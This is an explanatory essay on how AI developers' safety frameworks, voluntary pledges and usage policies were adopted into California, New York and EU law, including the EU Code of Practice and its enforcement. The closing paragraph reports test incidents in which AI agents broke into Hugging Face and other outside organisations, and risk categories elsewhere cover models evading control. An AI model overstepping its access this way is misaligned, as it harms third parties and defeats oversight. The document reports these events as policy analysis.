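# How AI developers' own safety frameworks and usage policies became part of the law

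## What companies wrote, and the ways law can adopt it

Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have written safety rules for themselves and conditions of use for their customers. In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it assesses, what level of model capability triggers safeguards, and what those safeguards are. In a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, it lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

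AI companies wrote their safety frameworks and usage policies before any law required them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built legal duties around these documents. Codification here means any step by which a law or regulation requires, refers to, enforces or copies a document or category that companies wrote first. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The documents contain decisions about how much harm is tolerable and who may impose it, so a law that adopts the documents may also adopt those decisions.

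### A safety framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its procedure in unusual detail, and its treatment of biological weapons shows every step.

OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track closely, using five criteria. Tests must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible causal path from it to harm. That harm must be severe, impossible at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research.

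OpenAI then describes two capability thresholds for each area. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

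Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined adversary could extract. If a score exceeds a preset level, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which weighs all the evidence and can order slower studies such as laboratory trials.

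A case in August 2026 showed how much judgment this leaves. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This is a weaker finding than concluding that Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI treated it as preliminary. The company still paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

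If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft and, before any outside release, have protections against misuse. To show that the misuse protections are sufficient, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch those who do before they cause unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. A Safeguards Report records the evidence and the remaining risk. At the Critical level, the framework instead calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

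The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot block the decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, may accept the remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The last element is the revision clause. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and amendments, like releases, go from the advisory group to the leadership. The people the framework constrains can therefore rewrite it, subject to the board. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling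 Policy* (2026), which has gone through nine versions since September 2023, has a stronger check on amendments, though it is still an internal one. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

### What a usage policy regulates

A usage policy binds the customer rather than the developer, and it covers a much broader range of subjects than a framework does. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* opens with Universal Usage Standards, prohibitions that apply to every user and every use. They prohibit malicious cyber activity, although a customer may search for software vulnerabilities with the proper consent. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the company also restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring but permits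 back-office and analytical work for law enforcement.

A separate part of the policy, the High-Risk Use Case Requirements, allows some uses on conditions. For example, legal, financial and employment applications need human oversight. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, these conditions apply only where the output reaches consumers. The same update replaced a blanket ban on political content with narrower restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. Legislatures ordinarily consider it their job to decide whether a police force may profile people with a language model, or whether a campaign may write its leaflets with one. Anthropic decided both questions in its terms of service, and it reserves the right to update its answers as the technology and its risks change.

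Safety frameworks and usage policies also overlap. OpenAI lists blocking customers who break its usage policy as one of the safeguards in its framework. A harm can also move from one document to the other, as persuasion did.

### The judgments inside the documents

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI removed it from the 2025 version, saying that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed answers from society at large. The company now handles persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a societal response but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. He seems right that the exclusion follows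 from the five criteria OpenAI chose rather than from any fact about persuasion. A requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable will tend to leave out damage that builds up slowly, however large the total.

Companies and legislators also choose how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI adds that its other safety measures cover smaller harms, and that a high threshold keeps attention on the worst ones. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of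 existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition.

Even a threshold that sounds technical can involve a decision of this sort. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that the High threshold in biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The danger to the public would be very different in those two cases, and the advisory group has to choose a point between them case by case.

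Both companies also state how competition may affect their safety commitments. Safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Otherwise, it would consider a pause but does not promise one.

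Anthropic openly argues for such clauses on the ground that a careful developer that stops alone leaves AI development to careless ones. The argument is serious, but the clauses make the public's protection depend partly on the conduct of the least careful competitor, and they let the company claiming the exception judge whether it applies.

### From pledge to statute

Law can take hold of these documents in several ways, which run roughly from weak to strong.

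1. A public pledge. Companies promise a practice to a government or an industry body, and only their reputation is at risk. Seventeen Chinese companies, among them Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of models before release, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recount.
2. A duty to publish. SB 53 obliges every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
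3. A duty to follow what the company published. SB 53 contains this duty as well, and New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 likewise requires large developers to implement the frameworks they publish. A departure from the company's own text then becomes a breach of law.
4. Acceptance as evidence of compliance. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to write a safety framework, and Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may use the voluntary code to demonstrate that it meets the binding duties of the AI Act.
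5. Audit against the company's text. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, and these cover commitments the platforms made under codes of conduct.
6. Copying a category or number into statute. SB 53 names help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control, which closely track the risks in company frameworks.

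When a law seems to copy what companies wrote, their influence is hard to prove, because governments and academics were discussing the same dangers at the time. Lawmakers also don't adopt everything. California used familiar categories but set a damage threshold far below OpenAI's. The EU Code, published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation among its four main risks, although OpenAI had dropped the related category of persuasion three months earlier.

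Regulatory scholars had names for much of this long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) describes rules that require a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, without prescribing the plan's contents. Food safety law does this when it requires a processing plant to identify where contamination can occur and set its own controls there. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited cases where regulators cannot easily measure the result they want and where firms differ too much for one uniform rule. Frontier AI fits the first condition well, because nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes that have not happened. It fits the second less clearly, because there are few leading developers and their frameworks are similar.

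Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed a stricter arrangement called enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and the state can punish violations. If the law requires firms to follow their own rules but no agency has to approve them, a firm can limit its legal exposure by promising little, and one that promises more takes on more legal risk. SB 53 provides for enforcement but not approval. OpenAI and Anthropic now address the statute in compliance documents separate from their voluntary frameworks.

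A law can penalize a developer for failing to follow its published framework and still let the developer replace that framework the next month. How far codification freezes early judgments depends on what the law fixes. It may fix a procedure, such as publishing and following a plan, and let the company revise the substance. If it fixes a category of risks, whoever wrote the law must act to add a risk that the category omits. A fixed number, such as 50 deaths or 10^26 computing operations, is easy to apply but may become outdated if the legislature does not update it as the technology changes. The law may also fix who decides, by giving the developer the task of judging what counts as dangerous and what protection is enough. This choice is easy to overlook and may prove the hardest to undo, because the public could amend every category and number in the statute and still have no part in writing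 the thresholds.

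## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

AI companies' first safety promises to governments were public pledges that no regulator was responsible for enforcing. On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. Anthropic released its first safety framework two months later.

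### Eight promises to the White House

The administration's fact sheet, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), gives part of the history. Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and the White House consulted twenty foreign governments on the commitments before announcing them. Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that July, but to discuss AI's risks in general. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) describes the safeguards as "brokered by" the administration, which suggests a negotiation, but the fact sheet does not identify who drafted the wording.

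The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it the companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
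5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where these commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. A company that lagged behind could keep releasing weaker models without triggering the duty to test them. The White House narrowed this gap in September 2023 with a second text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), signed by Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, and recognised that companies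 have different responsibilities depending on whether they build models or use them. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total number of signatories to sixteen.

The commitments carried no penalty of their own. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explained that the Federal Trade Commission might still pursue a company that broke one, because Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the agency act against deceptive business practices. But a promise to work on "advancing privacy" or "protecting children" would give the agency little to measure a company's conduct against.

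The companies intended to keep to the pledge until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the Biden White House called it only a first step towards binding obligations.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim extract from the text. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

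The average company satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

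Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The gap corresponds exactly to the difference between Palantir's two scores, which the paper lists as zero in one place and 100% in another. With either score, at least ten of the sixteen companies received zero. The second-lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

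These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding press reports and leaks, but the companies had promised to publish evidence only in the sixth commitment. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. On weight security, a company may have had a good reason not to disclose, since details could help someone steal the weights.

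High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or image models received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its end-to-end encryption hides the sexual exploitation of children from detection.

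The study also can't establish that the pledge changed what any company did, because a firm earned the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that signatories of future pledges report publicly, for instance after six months, on what they had done and whether it differed from what they would otherwise have done.

### Seoul and the promise to publish a framework

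The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea obtained a more specific pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the sixteen first signatories had also signed the White House pledge: its original seven signatories, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI and six organisations from outside the United States: Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

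The Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restate all eight White House items in a single paragraph. Each signatory also made a new promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

In the framework, a company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It had to explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models were to reaching them. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep risk below the thresholds and the procedure it would follow if a model reached one. The company promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds.

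This promise looked demanding, but it left most of the decisions to the companies. The text did not list the severe risks or set numerical thresholds. Companies were to define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and each company would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They could change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

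The signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public took part in assessing their risks and their frameworks. A company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders had taken part.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report for the summit, welcomed the pledge but told Tech Monitor (2024) that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

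It is hard to say precisely how many signatories kept the promise to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had no new document to write, because they had issued frameworks in 2023 and the duty to publish fell only on firms that had not already done so, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Bengio and colleagues later counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, which shows that the practice spread well beyond those two. That count is not a compliance rate for Seoul, because it mixes new frameworks with revisions and does not address the February deadline.

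### Who wrote the template

The idea of the frontier safety framework came partly from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits in advance to stop if a model becomes too capable for its protections. Anthropic used METR's term as the title of its first framework, and OpenAI followed with its own version. In 2023, the UK government published a list of safety practices for AI companies that included this approach.

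Some of the risk categories are older than the first company framework. In the White House commitments of July 2023, the companies agreed to give significant attention in their testing to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. OpenAI's framework and California's SB 53 later used similar categories. It is therefore hard to claim that legislators could only have got them from company frameworks. The companies may still have proposed the categories, since four of them had been meeting the White House for months and nobody has established who drafted the list.

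By the time of the Seoul summit, governments and AI developers were influencing each other. The main steps in the Seoul commitments (set thresholds, prepare safeguards, stop if they fail) closely match the procedure that Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted. Governments then asked other companies to follow it.

A nonprofit, several governments and the companies developed the template together, so calling it "company-written" is too strong. The term is accurate for the contents of each framework, including most of the value judgments, which the Seoul commitments left to the companies.

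### What the pledges gave to legislators

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments carried penalties, but the Seoul commitments made the safety framework, until then the practice of a few developers, a recognised type of document. After May 2024 a legislature could require one and expect companies to know what it was. Lawmakers did not first have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, a question on which they had little expertise. Companies that had already promised to write a framework could hardly object in principle to a law requiring one. SB 53 is the clearest example of this approach.

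The evidence for this influence is circumstantial, based on the order of events and the similarity between the documents. California might have required safety plans even without the Seoul summit. Wang and colleagues also point out that a voluntary public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

The frameworks promised at Seoul were also narrower than the 2023 pledge. In 2023 the companies had made promises about discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, as well as about weapons and cyberattacks. At Seoul they repeated all of these in general terms, but they agreed to set thresholds and publish a framework only for severe risks. Legislators who wanted to build on company practice therefore had a detailed model for preventing catastrophes but nothing as well developed for discrimination.

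### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, AI companies made another voluntary pledge at the White House. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Microsoft, one of the first seven signatories in 2023, did not sign, though its chief executive attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

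The one-page accord has four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

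More is known about the drafting of this accord than about that of the 2023 commitments, but the evidence is thin. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026) relied on an unnamed source for the claim that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was behind it. According to the retelling in NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner. He then worked with Nvidia's Jensen Huang on a set of principles and sent a draft to other executives. If this is right, the label "company-written" fits the accord better than either of the earlier pledges.

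The signatories of 2026 promised more internal oversight than those of 2023, who had agreed to let outside experts test their models but had said nothing about auditing the controls or making a board committee responsible for them. In other respects they promised less. The four layers set no thresholds and do not require companies to publish a framework. The auditors report to the board, whereas the 2023 signatories had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. The four layers also omit discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

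The two administrations also took different positions on legislation. In 2023 the White House stated that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and enforcement. The accord states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal weight. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) described it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, told Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the risks.

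Eastland notes that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had committed to independent evaluators before the meeting. If Congress codified the accord's audit requirement, it would be adopting a practice that those companies chose first, and it would still have to decide who may audit and what auditors must test.

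## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, gives a defined role to a voluntary code that AI companies can sign. The Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on "providers", the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, but states those duties in a few broad phrases. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how a provider can meet them. It is easy to overstate both how much a company gains by signing the Code and how much of the Code came from companies.

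### What a signature is worth

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Among other things, it requires providers to document the model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must assess and mitigate those risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

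The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act's threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but by some estimates hundreds would pass it within a few years, and it was already becoming outdated before anyone could enforce it. The experts asked the Commission to update the number, consider measures other than computing power, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

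Article 56 called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. The Code appeared on 10 July, and on 1 August the Commission issued an opinion that it met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Under Recital 117 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could also go further by formally approving a code and giving it "general validity" within the Union.

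Under Article 55(2) of the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", and only for the duties that the standard covers. A provider that uses neither route must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* differs from the Act by describing something close to this presumption for the Code itself, saying that regulators will assume that a provider following the Code meets the Act's requirements.

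A company that follows the Code offers its adherence as evidence of compliance, and the Commission can still ask whether that evidence is good enough. Under a presumption, the regulator would instead assume that the company complies unless it had grounds to conclude otherwise. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. This is a practical advantage, but signatories can still face enforcement.

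*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the Code as a placeholder and expects the standards, which would offer the stronger protection, to take three years or more.

### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and gathered input from more than 1,400 participants, according to ICAEW's *European Commission unveils AI Code of Practice* (2025). The participants included companies, academics, civil society groups, rightsholders and member states. Separate teams wrote the three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission chose the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter for their experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They spent nine months on the chapter, revising successive drafts after comments from providers, civil society and other experts.

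The Code was therefore not "company-written", but the number of participants is a poor guide to their influence. A company that expects to be bound by the text and has lawyers to read every draft may change more of it than hundreds of occasional commenters. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but did not say who had wanted what.

The drafting process gave each side some leverage. The Code was voluntary, so the drafters had a reason to write something the leading developers would sign. The companies knew that if the drafting failed, the Commission could impose its own rules.

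### The safety chapter from a provider's side

A company that has signed the safety chapter and is training a model above the threshold has four weeks after notifying the Commission to finalise a Safety and Security Framework, which must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework sets out when the company will test its models, how much risk it will accept, who is responsible, how it will revise the document, and when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

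The company next identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, which a model could make easier to cause or more destructive.
2. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
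4. Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for further risks, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights and to society. The Code's examples range from discrimination and loss of privacy to concentration of power and the welfare of animals. The company has much more discretion here because it decides which of these risks are systemic, though a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. When enforcement began, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Under the Code, a company must consider such threats but may conclude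 that its model poses none that are systemic.

For each risk it has identified, the company tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be verbal, such as "moderate". Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

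The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote and justified in its framework. It must leave a safety margin in case, for example, the tests underestimated the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code largely lets companies choose their safeguards against misuse, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to vetted users. Its security rules are more specific. A company must at least be able to resist an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also guard against insiders, including the model itself, by running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

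Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the company explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning fail. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can form their own view. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months.

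The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

None of these steps requires the AI Office's approval before the model is released. The arrangement is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, without the prior approval that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, but the regulator sees far more than it would if signatories only had to publish. The public sees much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

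### Does the Code codify company practice?

The most direct evidence comes from *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the day after the Code was released. The study covers the measures under all sixteen commitments in the third draft of the safety chapter. For each measure, the researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the model cards that accompany new models, for passages describing something similar. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures.

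This supports only a weak form of the claim that the Code codifies industry practice. Five companies out of more than a dozen can be a minority, and for the remaining measures the researchers found fewer than five. A relevant quotation shows that a company wrote about a practice, not that it followed the practice or accepted it on the Code's terms. Stelling and colleagues cautioned that their report did not indicate legal compliance. They also compared company documents with a draft, and the final version of the chapter has ten commitments instead of sixteen.

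Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to sort each of the four compulsory risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already had this design, with measurable capabilities and High and Critical levels. The Code allows no other format for the compulsory risks. A company that preferred to set limits by, say, the expected number of deaths could add that estimate to its capability tiers but could not replace them with it.

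The resemblance does not show who borrowed from whom, because the drafting of the Code was well under way when OpenAI published that version, and the companies at Seoul had already promised governments that they would set thresholds. Another passage resembles the Seoul text even more closely. It requires the framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed. The Seoul text says "how, if at all", and under either wording a company can comply by reporting that outsiders have no influence.

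Unlike OpenAI's framework, Measure 4.2 of the Code makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful. A signatory may go ahead only if it has found the risk acceptable. It could try to write its rivals' conduct into its own criteria, but it would then have to defend that choice to the AI Office. The Code does make a similar concession on security, where it exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

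Other provisions, such as the deadline for reporting a death to a European regulator, have little to do with existing company practice. Companies had no reason to include such a deadline in their voluntary policies.

The Code's definitions give company practice a more lasting influence. Many of the Code's provisions call for measures that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond "best practice". Best practice means whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The level of care expected under the Code therefore depends partly on what the regulated companies agree among themselves, and it rises without any amendment when they improve their methods. If they all neglect a problem, the definition still allows the AI Office to argue that the state of the art requires more, but the Office has to rely on outside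 research and governance to do so.

The Code takes its main tools, the framework and the capability tier, from companies' existing practice. It adds duties towards a regulator and requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework. It lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories of the code in September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta has not signed any part of the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Chinese developer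 DeepSeek is not on the list either.

If the safety chapter mostly repeated what companies had already promised, every company that made the Seoul commitments should have found it easy to accept. Consistent with this, xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that resembled its Seoul pledge. But Meta refused to sign the Code even though it had made the same pledge.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties. The Act requires nothing more of them, but in practice the AI Office may also hold them to the Code's standards. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If Mätzler is right, the AI Office is judging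 all providers by a voluntary text. However, this is one practitioner's view, and no court has tested it.

Signing also gives developers a say in how the Code works. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistent application. Many of the Code's requirements depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so discussions about how to apply them can matter as much as the text.

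### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models to test them, order corrective measures and impose fines. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). AP reports that the Commission can also shut a company out of the EU market.

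It used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, which fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported them that week. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems too late. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

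During a test in July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026) summarised that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without verifying it independently, and wrote that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

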